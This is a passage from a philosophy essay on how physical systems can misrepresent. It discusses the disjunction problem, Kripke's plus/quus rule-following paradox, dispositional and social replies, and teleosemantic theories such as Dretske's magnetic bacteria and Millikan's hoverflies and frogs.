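For "horse", this is (0.880 − 0.828) / √(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.92 × 0.08), or about 0.64. A third measure is how often the state fires when X is present.

| Measure | Horse | Horse or cow at dusk | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in probability | 0.057 | 0.050 | Horse |
| Correlation coefficient | 0.64 | 0.78 | Horse or cow at dusk |
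| Probability of firing, given X | 0.978 | 0.968 | Horse |

The correlation coefficient reaches 1 only if the state fires for every X and for nothing else. By that standard, "horse" has 60 mismatches: 20 horses that didn't set off the state and 40 cows that did. "Horse or cow at dusk" has only 30, all of them animals in that category that didn't set it off.

The increase in probability favours "horse", but this result depends on how many cows the viewer sees by day. Nothing is both a horse and a cow, so the increase for the disjunction is the increase for "horse" plus the change for "cow at dusk". That change is slightly negative, because the state fires for 80% of cows at dusk and for 92% of all the animals. Suppose the viewer sees another 1,000 cows by day and none of them sets off the state. The state then fires for only 46% of the animals, so its firing now raises the probability of a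 cow at dusk. The increase becomes 0.507 for "horse" and 0.525 for the disjunction, so the disjunction is now favoured. The viewer responds to each kind of animal exactly as she did before, yet her 40 mistakes now count as true thoughts because she saw more cows that she didn't mistake for horses. Roche and Sober think that a good theory should be able to handle cases in which both kinds of animal make the state more likely. The increase in probability can never handle them, because adding the second kind always raises the score in such cases.

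The third measure is more stable, because extra cows by day don't change it. Robert Rupert's "best test" theory uses it for natural kinds such as horses and gold. On this theory, a term stands for the kind whose members set it off most efficiently. The restriction to natural kinds excludes narrow descriptions such as "side-on cow at dusk", which could otherwise score higher than "horse", but some rivals may remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a small child might think of a pig more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on meeting a pig. If questions form a natural kind, the child's "pig" thoughts would be about the question.

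This measure also favours causes inside the body. A horse affects the viewer's state only by way of some pattern of light on her retina. Let H be the presence of a horse, R the presence of that pattern and B the firing of the state. Roche and Sober use the following equation:

P(B | H) − P(B) = [P(R | H) − P(R)] / [1 − P(R)] × [P(B | R) − P(B)]

The first factor on the right is less than 1 unless every horse produces the pattern. So the horse raises the probability of the state by less than the retinal pattern does, and "horse" ranks below the pattern. Roche and Sober found one formula, the difference between the squares of two probabilities, that can rank "horse" above both the disjunction and the retinal pattern. They don't recommend it, since there is no apparent reason to square the probabilities instead of cubing them, and it also fails when both kinds of animal make the state more likely.

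Some candidates always occur together, so no probability can separate them. In the comments on Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan adapts Quine's rabbit example to a cow and its undetached parts, which are always present together. Dan Ryder replies that explanations in terms of whole objects are more natural. That may be right, but it relies on something beyond the correlations. The viewer at dusk would be wrong on either reading, since a cow has no horse parts.

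To choose between contents, Roche, Sober and Shapiro use two considerations besides the strength of the correlation. One is natural selection. They identify circumstances in which selection would lead organisms to form a belief with the content X and not the safer "X or Y". In *Hypotheses that attribute false beliefs*, Roche and Sober show that organisms that take risks in forming beliefs can be fitter than those that don't. For example, "horse or cow" is false less often than "horse", but it is not much use to someone who needs something to ride.

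The other consideration is the Akaike Information Criterion, which scores a statistical model by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The penalty is needed because a model with many parameters tends to fit accidents in the data and then predict badly. On this approach, hypotheses about what a state means are models of this kind. A hypothesis on which the viewer is never wrong may fit her past responses very well, but that does not guarantee it the best score.

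Roche and Sober describe the problems they solve with this criterion as epistemological. They ask how an observer should choose between "horse" and "horse or cow at dusk" based on the evidence. The criterion could give an observer good grounds for choosing "horse" without explaining what makes "horse" the right choice.

### States that are wrong every time

The viewer is usually right about horses, but some kinds of state might be wrong nearly every time and always in the same way. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, calls this reliable misrepresentation. Her main example is colour. Perhaps tomatoes don't have the redness that people see in them, only surfaces that reflect light in various ways. If so, seeing a tomato as red is a mistake, and people will make the same mistake whenever they look at it. She compares such a state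 to a university entrance test that gives each candidate much the same score every time but doesn't measure what it should.

The theories in this section allow for occasional errors by pointing to something else that has gone wrong, such as bad light or a causal connection that depends on a stronger one. In the colour case, nothing else need be wrong. If nothing is really red, someone who sees her car as red is mistaken even when the light is good and her eyes are healthy. The experience is still useful, because always seeing the car as red helps her find it in a car park.

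None of these theories can easily count the experience as false. The way the surface reflects light causes the experience both in training and in good conditions, so that is what the experience would represent. A correlational theory gives the same result. If nothing is red, the probability that the tomato is red is zero whether or not anyone has the experience, so the experience does not correlate positively with redness.

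Fodor's theory requires that if redness did not cause the experience, reflecting surfaces would not cause it either. But if nothing is red, redness causes no experiences, while reflecting surfaces cause them all the time. Fodor allows laws about properties that nothing has, so he could say that a law connects redness with the experience and that the connection with reflecting surfaces depends on that law. Mendelovici answers that the connection with surfaces is as strong as any Fodor relies on, and that there is no independent reason to believe in a second, stronger one.

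She objects that a theory of representation should not settle whether colour experience is always wrong. She does not argue in this paper that it is. If one of these theories were true, a person could conclude that some things are red from having experiences of red in good conditions, without examining any surfaces.

A defender can reply that colour experiences simply represent ways of reflecting light, and that any impression to the contrary is a weak intuition. Mendelovici thinks other evidence also bears on content, including how people reason. Someone who picks up books in a dark room can recognise a dictionary by its heaviness, and she may also infer that it would be hard to lift on the Moon. Mendelovici suggests that the feeling represents heaviness as a property of the dictionary itself, although it responds to the pull between the dictionary and the Earth. That would explain both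 why the person is good at finding the dictionary and why she is wrong about the Moon. But a defender could explain her inference equally well by saying that the feeling is accurate and the mistake lies in a separate belief that things weigh the same everywhere.

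## What makes it the case that a system is under one rule rather than another?

The theories in the previous section do not easily explain why a viewer's state means "horse" rather than "horse or cow at dusk", because both contents fit the way the state had behaved. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, Saul Kripke described a similar difficulty in arithmetic, where two rules can fit everything a person has done even if she has never made a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that he offered it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke".

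### Plus and quus

Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. (Everybody has some largest number, so a reader who has gone further can put a bigger one in its place.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she works it out and says 125. A sceptic replies that she should have said 5, because in the past she used "+" to stand for quus and not for plus. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the definition:

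- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Jones has said that 7 + 5 is 12 and that 40 + 55 is 95. These answers are right for both plus and quus, and so is every other correct sum she has done.

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125 but doubts that "+" stood for plus when Jones used it. Kripke calls this suggestion wild, but it is not logically impossible, so if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false. The sceptic lets her remember everything and inspect every fact about her past behaviour, her mind and her body, so if she still can't find that fact, it is not for lack of evidence. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, therefore takes the problem to be about what meaning consists in, not about how people know what they mean. The problem also applies to the present, because if nothing made it the case yesterday that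 Jones meant plus, nothing does today.

The problem arises for any word that applies to new cases. For example, Jones's past uses of "green" also fit the meaning "green until next year and blue after that".

Even if Jones has a special feeling whenever she adds, that feeling doesn't determine what she should say about 68 and 57, any more than a headache would. Plus is a simpler function than quus, but simplicity, like the Akaike Information Criterion in the previous section, only helps an observer choose between hypotheses about what she meant.

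David Lewis gave simplicity a larger role. He held that words stand for the most natural properties that fit their use, where things that share a natural property really are alike. For Lewis, adding is going on in the same way, whereas "quadding is worse by a disjunction". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both the properties in scientific laws and mathematical functions. Lewis's proposal also has trouble with mistakes. "Horse" is more natural than "horse or cow at dusk", but it doesn't fit the 40 occasions when a cow set off the viewer's state. A follower of Lewis would have to say how many misfits naturalness can outweigh.

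### Rules for interpreting rules

Jones might protest that she learned addition as a general method, not from a list of examples. To add 68 and 57, she would count out 68 marbles, count out 57 more, push the two heaps together and count them all. Kripke's sceptic replies that her past uses of "count" fit another meaning too. Perhaps she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it was formed by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more things in it, in which case the answer is 5. Jones could give a further rule for interpreting "count", but she would have to put that rule into words or other signs, and the sceptic could reinterpret those as well.

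The regress shows that interpretation can't connect every rule with its applications. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. John Haugeland, as Toribio (2008) reports in *Normativity*, similarly concluded that people must be able to comply with some rules without using further rules of the same sort.

Wright (2012) distinguishes the question of which rule a person used to follow from that of what the rule she grasps requires of her now. The sceptic's story about quus raises the first question about Jones. But even if Jones could prove that she had always meant plus, she would still have to get from that rule to the answer 125. If every such step needed another rule, she could never reach the answer.

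Boghossian adds that thoughts in general can't get their content from people's following rules, because following a rule requires thoughts that already have content. To castle correctly in chess, for example, a player has to see where the pieces are and know whether castling is allowed in that position. If all thoughts got their content from rule-following, a thinker would need contentful thoughts before she could have any. Boghossian therefore considers "rule-following" a misleading name for Kripke's problem, which is about how anything can have a correctness condition.

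### Dispositions

Dispositions seem to offer a way out, because they work without interpretation. A glass can break without interpreting anything. Jones was disposed to answer 125 to "68 + 57" before anyone asked. On a simple dispositional theory, to mean plus is to be disposed to answer any question of the form "x + y" with the sum. Quus, as Sider defines it, doesn't match her dispositions.

Kripke first objects that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls these numbers inaccessible. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for inaccessible numbers. Jones has no disposition to give either answer in those cases, so her dispositions fit both functions.

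People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to "19 + 19" and 115 to "68 + 57". Most people would say that he means plus and gets some sums wrong. But if he means whatever function he is disposed to compute, he means addition without carrying, so 28 is the right answer, and so is every other answer he is disposed to give.

Toribio uses an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's that helps show what has gone wrong. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the shopper's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. A rule that a theorist reads off Smith's dispositions is like the detective's list. Smith can't break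 it, because the theorist would change it to match whatever he does.

This has the same form as the disjunction problem. Boghossian points out that causal theories of content are a kind of dispositional theory, since on those theories a symbol means whatever property a person is disposed to apply it to.

| | The viewer at dusk | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary description | Means "horse", and is wrong about some cows | Means plus, and is wrong when he needs to carry |
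| Content that fits all the responses | "Horse or cow at dusk" | Addition without carrying |
| Errors if that is the content | None | None |

The finitude objection applies to horses as well. A person can't be disposed to call a horse on a distant planet "horse" if she would die on the way there, so her dispositions also fit the meaning "nearby horse". They would fit this rival meaning even if she never made an error, such as mistaking a cow for a horse.

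Kripke also objected that a disposition concerns what Jones will say, whereas meaning concerns what she should say. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning involves any "should". In 2015 Boghossian set this objection aside and offered another. He argued that Jones is disposed to answer 125 because she means plus, and that this is so even when she keeps quiet. Nothing explains itself, so meaning plus can't be the same thing as having that disposition. A dispositionalist could reply that a general disposition can explain a particular one. For example, someone's general aversion to risk explains why she is disposed to turn down a particular investment. Similarly, a disposition to give sums could explain a disposition to say 125. The objections from finitude and error are harder to answer.

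### Idealising the errors away

A dispositionalist can answer both objections by asking what people would do in better circumstances. Simon Blackburn pointed out that even a glass has dispositions it will never show. An ordinary glass would decay long before it reached Alpha Centauri, but it is still true that it would break if someone struck it there. Perhaps Jones would likewise give the sum of two inaccessible numbers if nothing got in her way.

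In 1989 Boghossian had some sympathy for this appeal to idealisation. Physicists use the ideal gas laws without knowing everything else that would be true if there were ideal gases. But some idealisations are plainly illegitimate. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that doesn't give it the ability to overtake hares. Nobody had a systematic way of separating the good idealisations from the bad, and Boghossian thought it was up to Kripke to show that the idealisation in Jones's case was a bad one.

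By 2015 he had come to think that it was, because the glass could reach Alpha Centauri without changing its physical nature, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to deal with inaccessible numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that with such a brain Jones would beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would infer that she has the potential to be world champion. This seems right, because the idealisation describes some other being, and what that being would say is not a fact about Jones's dispositions.

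To deal with mistakes, the dispositionalist has to select the dispositions that determine meaning. The usual choice is what a person is disposed to say in conditions where she can't go wrong. Like the "good conditions" of the previous section, these have to exclude error without mentioning content. Boghossian argues that no description can do both, because what people come to believe depends on what else they believe. Suppose Neil sees a currawong, a black and white Australian bird, and thinks it is a magpie. He may think that magpies look like that, or that the only birds nearby are magpies. He may believe that the Pope is always right and that the Pope has called this bird a magpie. Endlessly many beliefs could lead him to the same mistake, and the conditions would have to exclude them all. But the dispositionalist can't identify these beliefs in non-semantic terms without already having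 a theory of content.

This is a strong argument against anyone who wants a guarantee that no mistake will occur. It has less force for a simple creature with few other beliefs to interfere, and it doesn't directly rule out a theory that requires less than a guarantee, such as the one Jared Warren offered in 2020. On his view, Jones means plus if she stably gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, meaning those where nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with her thinking. "Stably" means that the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as she answers more questions.

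The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jones could satisfy this description while meaning some other function and getting it wrong. Warren could fairly answer that the objection begs the question, because on his theory anyone with that disposition means plus. But he also has to account for someone like Smith, who may be sober, rested and attentive and still forget to carry. If Smith's situation counts as normal, he means addition without carrying and makes no mistake. If it doesn't, the theorist needs a reason to call a clear-headed man abnormal, and the obvious reason is that he gets his sums wrong.

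In 1989 Boghossian thought that Kripke had given no good reason to reject the view that content is real but irreducible. Kripke had called this view desperate and mysterious, but Boghossian found no argument that irreducible content was impossible. In 2015 he drew the weaker conclusion that either facts about content are irreducible or what people mean is indeterminate. He did not conclude either time that nobody means anything. If content is irreducible, it is a fact that Jones means plus, but there is no way to explain what makes it so without appealing to meaning.

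### Agreement with other people

Kripke proposed, on Wittgenstein's behalf, what he called a sceptical solution. It accepts that no fact about Jones makes it the case that she means plus, and instead describes when people are entitled to say that she does. They may say so if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her wrong answers are not bizarre. This practice is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the same way. If we consider Jones entirely on her own, however, we can never say that she has gone wrong, and so we can never say that she means anything.

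Boghossian doubts that other people are essential here. We could just as well say that Jones means plus if she has answered most questions so far with the sum, and this condition mentions nobody else. Kripke can't object to the word "sum", because he allows himself ordinary language when he describes what people do. Boghossian also argues that someone who knows he is drunk and bad at arithmetic shouldn't insist that Jones agree with him. He wants her to agree with the answers he gives when he adds reliably, which is just to want her to give the sum. Even if everyone judged meaning by agreement, this would show only that our language is social, not that a solitary language is impossible.

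The sceptical solution may also face the original problem. On the usual reading, sentences such as "Jones means plus" have a use but don't state facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a sentence with a use has conditions for its correct use. Something must determine these conditions rather than others that fit all its uses so far.

A stronger theory identifies correctness with agreement. Crispin Wright defended a version in 1980, though he seems to have given it up later. On this theory, an individual is wrong when she departs from the community, but the community as a whole has no standard to meet. Boghossian replies that a cow that looks enough like a horse at dusk could fool 17,000 people as easily as it fools one. People have similar eyes and brains, so they make similar mistakes. If everyone in a village is disposed to call that cow a horse, then the theory implies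 that "horse" means "horse or cow at dusk" in the village, and a villager who calls it one has made no mistake. The disjunction problem therefore arises for communities as well as for individuals.

Kripke did not hold this theory, and warned that it would be a social version of dispositionalism. His sceptical solution lets the villagers say later that they were all wrong, for instance after somebody walks up to the animal with a torch. But if there are no facts about meaning, then before anyone looked, no fact about what "horse" meant that evening made them wrong.

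### Brandom and the practice of holding people to account

Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), gives other people a different role. He begins with Kant's claim that everything in nature acts according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its conception of a law. A stone needs no idea of gravity to fall as the law of gravity describes, whereas a chess player moves her bishop diagonally because she takes the rules to require it.

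Because of the regress of interpretations, Brandom can't treat every such conception as a rule that the player has put into words, so he looks for norms that are implicit in what people do. Suppose the members of a chess club have never put the rules into words. When someone slides a bishop straight up the board, the others make him put it back, and if he refuses, they don't count his win. They treat the move as incorrect. Brandom thinks conversation works similarly. Someone who says "there is a horse" commits herself to whatever follows from it, for example that there is an animal in the field, and others can ask what entitles her to say so. What she means depends on these commitments and entitlements.

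The theory depends on what it is to treat a move as incorrect. If this is only a matter of reacting in a certain way, such as putting the bishop back, then the club's reactions are just more behaviour. They are finite, they fit many rules, and some may be mistakes. Brandom sees this difficulty and describes the practice in normative terms from the start. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* explains that he wants the notion of a social norm to be a primitive in a theory of meaning. Critics ask whether this is enough to choose between plus and quus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection is that a pattern of correct and incorrect noises may fit more than one interpretation, even if we take the correctness for granted. Anyone asking how a physical system could come under a standard at all would also still want to know where the norms of the practice came from.

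Brandom allows that a whole community can be wrong. Each person keeps track of what other people are committed to and distinguishes what they take to be true from what is true. She can draw this distinction for everyone in the village at once, and for her own past opinions. On his view, objective correctness is a distinction that everybody draws from her own point of view, and the majority has no special authority. This fits ordinary practice better than the theory that agreement is correctness. Haugeland nevertheless objected that social accounts in general confuse what is proper in a community with what is true. It could be proper by the village's standards to call a cow a horse at dusk, but the cow would still not be a horse. Brandom can describe a villager who says this about her neighbours, but it is less clear that he can explain what would make it true if nobody ever said it.

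### Conforming, being subject and following

A system conforms to a rule if it does what the rule requires, for whatever reason. It is subject to a rule if the rule is a standard by which what it does is correct or incorrect. A person follows a rule if she grasps it and acts as she does because of it. The following drivers show how one of these can hold without another. All but the last are on a road with a speed limit of 30 km/h.

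| Driver | Conforms? | Subject to the limit? | Follows it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the sign and slows to 25 because of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misses the sign, but is stuck behind a tractor at 25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misses the sign and drives at 50 | No | Yes | No |
| Drives at 25 on a private track with no limit | Yes | No | No |

Someone can also try to follow the limit and break it, for instance because her speedometer reads too low.

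People can be subject to a rule, and generally conform to it because of the rule, without grasping it. This was important to Wilfrid Sellars, whose work Brandom develops, and Jim O'Shea discusses it in a paper in Achourioti, Andrade and Staudacher's *Proceedings of the Graduate Philosophy Conference on Normativity* (2009). Sellars held that the norms a community endorses produce regularities in how its members speak. For example, parents who think children ought to call horses "horses" will correct a child until she does. She then conforms to the norm because her parents endorse it, not because she has considered it. In such cases, however, someone else does grasp the norm.

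The argument from misrepresentation requires only that a system be subject to a standard. Conforming to a rule is not enough to make a system subject to it, because Jones's past answers conform to plus, to quus and to endlessly many other rules. Conforming isn't necessary either, since a false thought is subject to a standard it fails to meet. The system also doesn't have to follow the rule, because the viewer at dusk doesn't consult a rule for "horse" and try to obey it, yet her thought is false.

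The Kantian contrast therefore doesn't settle whether a physical system can misrepresent. It distinguishes beings that act on their conception of a law from things that behave as laws describe, but the speeding driver who missed the sign does neither with respect to the speed limit. Acting on a conception of a law may matter more for responsibility. Toribio describes someone who falls on the stairs because an optical illusion makes her see ten steps when there are twelve. She misrepresents the stairs but can't reasonably be blamed. Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and has learned that Paris is larger than St Louis, yet he says that St Louis is larger than London. He is wrong too, but he can be asked for his reasons and is to blame for not doing better.

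Kripke's problem still applies to being subject to a rule. The driver is subject to the speed limit because legislators set it, and they already had thoughts with content. If the viewer's brain state is subject to the standard "horse" and nobody set that standard, something else must make the standard "horse" rather than "horse or cow at dusk". Ruth Millikan answered Kripke by appealing to biological purposes, which come from natural selection rather than anybody's intentions.

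## Can biological function supply the standard?

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The noise is useful to doctors, but it doesn't explain why people have hearts. Pumping does, because animals whose hearts pumped blood survived and had offspring that inherited such hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function (the effect for which natural selection kept it), and the noise is a by-product.

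The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an influential definition that Karen Neander gave in 1991. Roughly, a part of an organism has the function of doing whatever parts of that type did to help the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, provided that natural selection favoured the genes for the part as a result. The definition doesn't mention what a particular part can do now. A heart too damaged to pump has no disposition to pump, but it is still a heart, and earlier hearts spread because they pumped. So the damaged heart has the function of pumping and is failing to perform it.

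Biological function seems to supply a standard from causal history alone. Nobody intended hearts to pump, but pumping is still the function of a heart that has stopped. The standard therefore applies even to things that fail to meet it, though philosophers disagree about whether it is really a norm. It also doesn't depend on what usually happens. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, points out that a sperm has a tail for swimming to an egg, although very few sperm get there.

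Parts can lose their functions over evolutionary time, as when penguins' forelimbs stopped being for flying. For this reason, some versions of the theory count only recent selection. In 1975, Cummins proposed a rival theory that leaves out history and identifies a part's function with what the part contributes to some activity of the whole system. Critics object that a heart that can't pump contributes nothing to circulation, so it is hard to see how it could count as malfunctioning on this theory.

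Some philosophers of biology deny that natural selection is a cause. They think that selection explanations are statistical and that the causes of evolution act on individual organisms. *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) argues that if they are right, selection is a poor source of functions, and philosophers should look for purposes in the activity of individual organisms. A defender might reply that the definition needs only facts about individuals. Ancestors' hearts pumped, this kept the ancestors alive, and so they left descendants with hearts.

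### Dretske's bacteria

Having a function is not enough to give something content. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, borrows an example from Carolyn Price. The heart's contractions cause the blood to distribute oxygen, but it would be strange to say that they tell the blood to do so. A heart can fail to perform its function without being wrong about anything. Teleosemantic theories, which derive content from selected functions, therefore need an account of which functions give a state content.

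Dretske, in his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*, appealed to the function of indicating something. Indicating is close to what he had earlier called carrying information, so a state can't indicate what is not the case. But a state can fail to perform its function of indicating something. Feser (2010) explains the idea with a faulty doorbell. When it rings by itself, people still take the ring to mean that somebody has pushed the button, because a doorbell's function is to indicate that. A doorbell gets its function from people, so Dretske needed an example in which the function came from a biological need.

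He chose bacteria that live in the sea and can't survive in water that is rich in oxygen. They contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field like compass needles. In the northern hemisphere, a bacterium that swims towards magnetic north also swims down, away from the oxygen near the surface. If somebody holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it up into water that kills them. This looks like what Dretske was after, "nature's way of making a mistake". (Real magnetic bacteria are less uniform. WHOI's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) describes one from New England that swims the other way.)

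Dretske was not satisfied, however, because the history of selection fits two descriptions of the magnetosomes' function. They may have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen, in which case they misrepresent when the bar magnet is near. But their function may instead be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bar magnet changes that field and the magnetosomes line up with it correctly, so the bacteria die without any misrepresentation. Selection fits both descriptions because the ancestors' magnetosomes indicated oxygen-free water by indicating magnetic north.

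Giving the bacteria a second way of finding oxygen-free water doesn't help. If they also had light sensors and swam away from light, their internal state could have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light", and again the bar magnet would cause no error. Dretske concluded that a state has a determinate content only if the creature can learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing, because then there is no fixed list of signals that the state could mean instead.

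Critics dispute whether this works. The requirement also seems to rule out error in innate perceptual systems, and Dretske appears to have dropped it two years later. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that the later version fails too, though in ways that suggest a better theory.

### What the users of a state need

Millikan looks at how a state is used as well as what causes it. On her account, every representation passes from a system that produces it to one or more systems that respond to it, which she calls its consumers. The producer and consumer can be two animals or two parts of one animal. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm and look down when they hear a snake alarm. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive.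 An eagle alarm is therefore false when there is no eagle, even if three in ten eagle alarms are given with no eagle present.

More exactly, the content of a state is the condition that must hold for its consumers to perform their function in what Millikan calls the "Normal" way. This is how earlier consumers performed the function on the occasions that explain why such consumers still exist. The Normal way need not be the most common. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. Even if most splashes were false alarms, a splash could still mean danger, because diving helped the beavers' ancestors only when there was danger.

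The same account covers signals that no animal has given before. A honey bee tells others where nectar is by dancing, and the length and direction of part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of the flowers. Bees that found nectar by following earlier dances succeeded because of this correspondence. It also assigns a place to a dance of a slightly different length, so even a new dance can be wrong about where the nectar is.

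Millikan's account gives a definite answer about what the magnetic bacteria represent. Swimming north helped their ancestors only when it took them away from oxygen, so the course notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* give her reading as "away from oxygen" rather than "towards north". If that is right, the bar magnet produces a misrepresentation.

The account also handles the viewer who mistook a cow for a horse better than correlation did. Her state had fired for 880 horses and 40 cows at dusk. Suppose, as Millikan allows, that learning can give a state a function, and that the viewer relies on this state when she wants something to ride. Fetching a saddle was worthwhile for some of the 880 horses and useless for the 40 cows. The successes explain why she still relies on the state, and they all involved horses. Her state therefore means "horse", and would still mean that if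 the farmer bought more cows.

Fetching a saddle also requires gravity, but nobody thinks the viewer's state means "there is a horse and gravity is working". Some of Millikan's interpreters answer this objection by saying that the content includes only conditions specific to the state, which rules out gravity because it is there whether or not the state fires.

### Hoverflies and quoverflies

Millikan used the same approach to answer Kripke's question about plus and quus. Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts after passing females. It doesn't fly straight at the female. It turns so as to intercept her, and the turn depends on a moving spot on its retina:

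turn = angle of the spot from the centre − (1/10 × its angular velocity) ± 180°

Suppose the spot is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second. Then 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so the fly should turn through 130°. The rule works because female hoverflies are all about the same size and fly at about 8 metres per second. The fly presumably has no inner statement of the rule, so nothing needs interpreting and Kripke's regress doesn't start. Its turning mechanism exists because earlier mechanisms of that kind produced turns that fitted the rule, which brought males and females together.

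Suppose no female had ever flown past a male in a way that made the spot move at between 500° and 510° per second. The hoverfly's history would then also fit the "quoverfly rule", which is the same except that the fly should stay where it is at those speeds. Millikan replies that following a rule with that exception does not explain why earlier males caught females, because the exception adds nothing to the explanation. Similarly, a red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm because of the fur, and its colour is irrelevant.

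She also considers a case in which every normal male has a blind spot for those speeds, so that the flies' dispositions fit the quoverfly rule exactly. The flies are still subject to the original rule, because staying still at those speeds never helped any ancestor reproduce. A blind or crippled male is also subject to the rule because he is a male hoverfly, even though he has no disposition to make the right turns. The theory therefore avoids Kripke's objections about finitude and error.

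This reply assumes an objective difference between a simple rule and one with an arbitrary exception. Millikan openly acknowledges this assumption and doesn't try to prove it. David Lewis's appeal to natural properties requires a similar assumption, but Millikan's theory avoids his difficulty with mistakes. On her theory, the 40 occasions when a cow set off the viewer's state don't count against the state meaning "horse", because they contributed nothing to the success that explains the state.

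Nobody is born with a mechanism for adding, so the hoverfly is only a model for the woman who answers 125 to "68 + 57". Millikan argues that learning can give an individual purposes that none of its ancestors had. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise the suggestion that following quus does not explain why our predecessors survived. The same reasoning would apply to a person's own successes. If a shopkeeper's sums have kept her in business, they did so because they were sums, and an exception for numbers she has never used does not help explain her success.

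### What does the frog get wrong?

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and usually catches a fly. If an experimenter flicks a small dark pellet past, the frog snaps at that too. Whether it has made a mistake depends on what the state in its visual system means.

| What sets off the state | "Fly" | "Frog food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
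| A small, dark beetle that frogs can eat | Error | Correct | Correct |
| A pellet | Error | Error | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand, in a frog with brain damage | Error | Error | Error |

Fodor used the frog to argue that selection can't determine which of these contents is the right one. He imagined a pond where the flies, and nothing else, are small, dark, moving things. Snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have helped the frog's ancestors just as much as snapping at flies, so we can describe the function of the visual system either way. But if the content depends on which description we choose, we have not explained the content in natural terms.

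The difficulty remains in ponds where some small, dark, moving things are not food. The frog's visual system survived because it responded to small, dark, moving things and because this provided food. Millikan's reply about quoverflies doesn't help here, because both facts are part of why the system survived, unlike the colour of the coat.

Millikan's own theory implies that the state means "frog food". The state's consumer is the mechanism that moves the tongue, which has the function of feeding the frog. That mechanism fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. When a pellet triggers the state, the state therefore misrepresents the pellet as food.

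On Neander's theory, a sensory state represents what the system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. Selection can favour a way of responding only if some animals respond that way, and frogs' eyes respond to size, darkness and movement, not to nutritional value. The theory therefore implies that the frog that snaps at the pellet has seen it accurately, while the frog with brain damage that snaps at a hand has misrepresented it.

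Neander's theory also has to explain why the frog's state is not about the light that reaches its eye. She answers that responding to the light was a means of responding to the thing that reflected it, and not the other way round. On this account, the magnetic bacteria wouldn't represent oxygen, because oxygen doesn't act on their magnets. She would presumably have to say that the bar magnet doesn't cause them to misrepresent anything.

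Paul Pietroski invented a story that makes Millikan's reading seem strange. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no snorf here". But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, these kimu will run towards it. Pietroski thinks it more natural to say that they see red and like it, and Neander can agree. Millikan accepts the consequence and replies that a state can represent something other than the property that causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not represent something as food, because being nutritious is invisible.

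Critics have also argued that Millikan's theory makes contents absurdly specific. An infected fly makes the frog ill, and catching a healthy fly doesn't help a frog that a crow is about to eat. So the frog's state might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system can't have the function of producing states that match this condition, because nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries information about it. This restriction seems sensible, but it brings her closer to Neander, since it makes content depend partly on what the producer can detect.

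Nicholas Agar proposes combining the properties, so that the state means "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez thinks the state represents the natural kind that explains why those properties go together, which would be something like "fly". Karl Bergman accepts that the content is indeterminate but compares this to ordinary vagueness, and thinks human beliefs don't have the same problem. Artiga (2020) says in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that the indeterminacy problem has done much to persuade people that the whole project might fail.

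The disagreement is limited, however, because the last row of the table is an error on every reading. The response to the hand would be correct only if the system had the function of responding to hands, and no ancestor benefited from doing that. A state can therefore be wrong because of its history, even when that history doesn't settle exactly what the state means. But we can't say whether the response to the pellet is an error until we choose between the theories.

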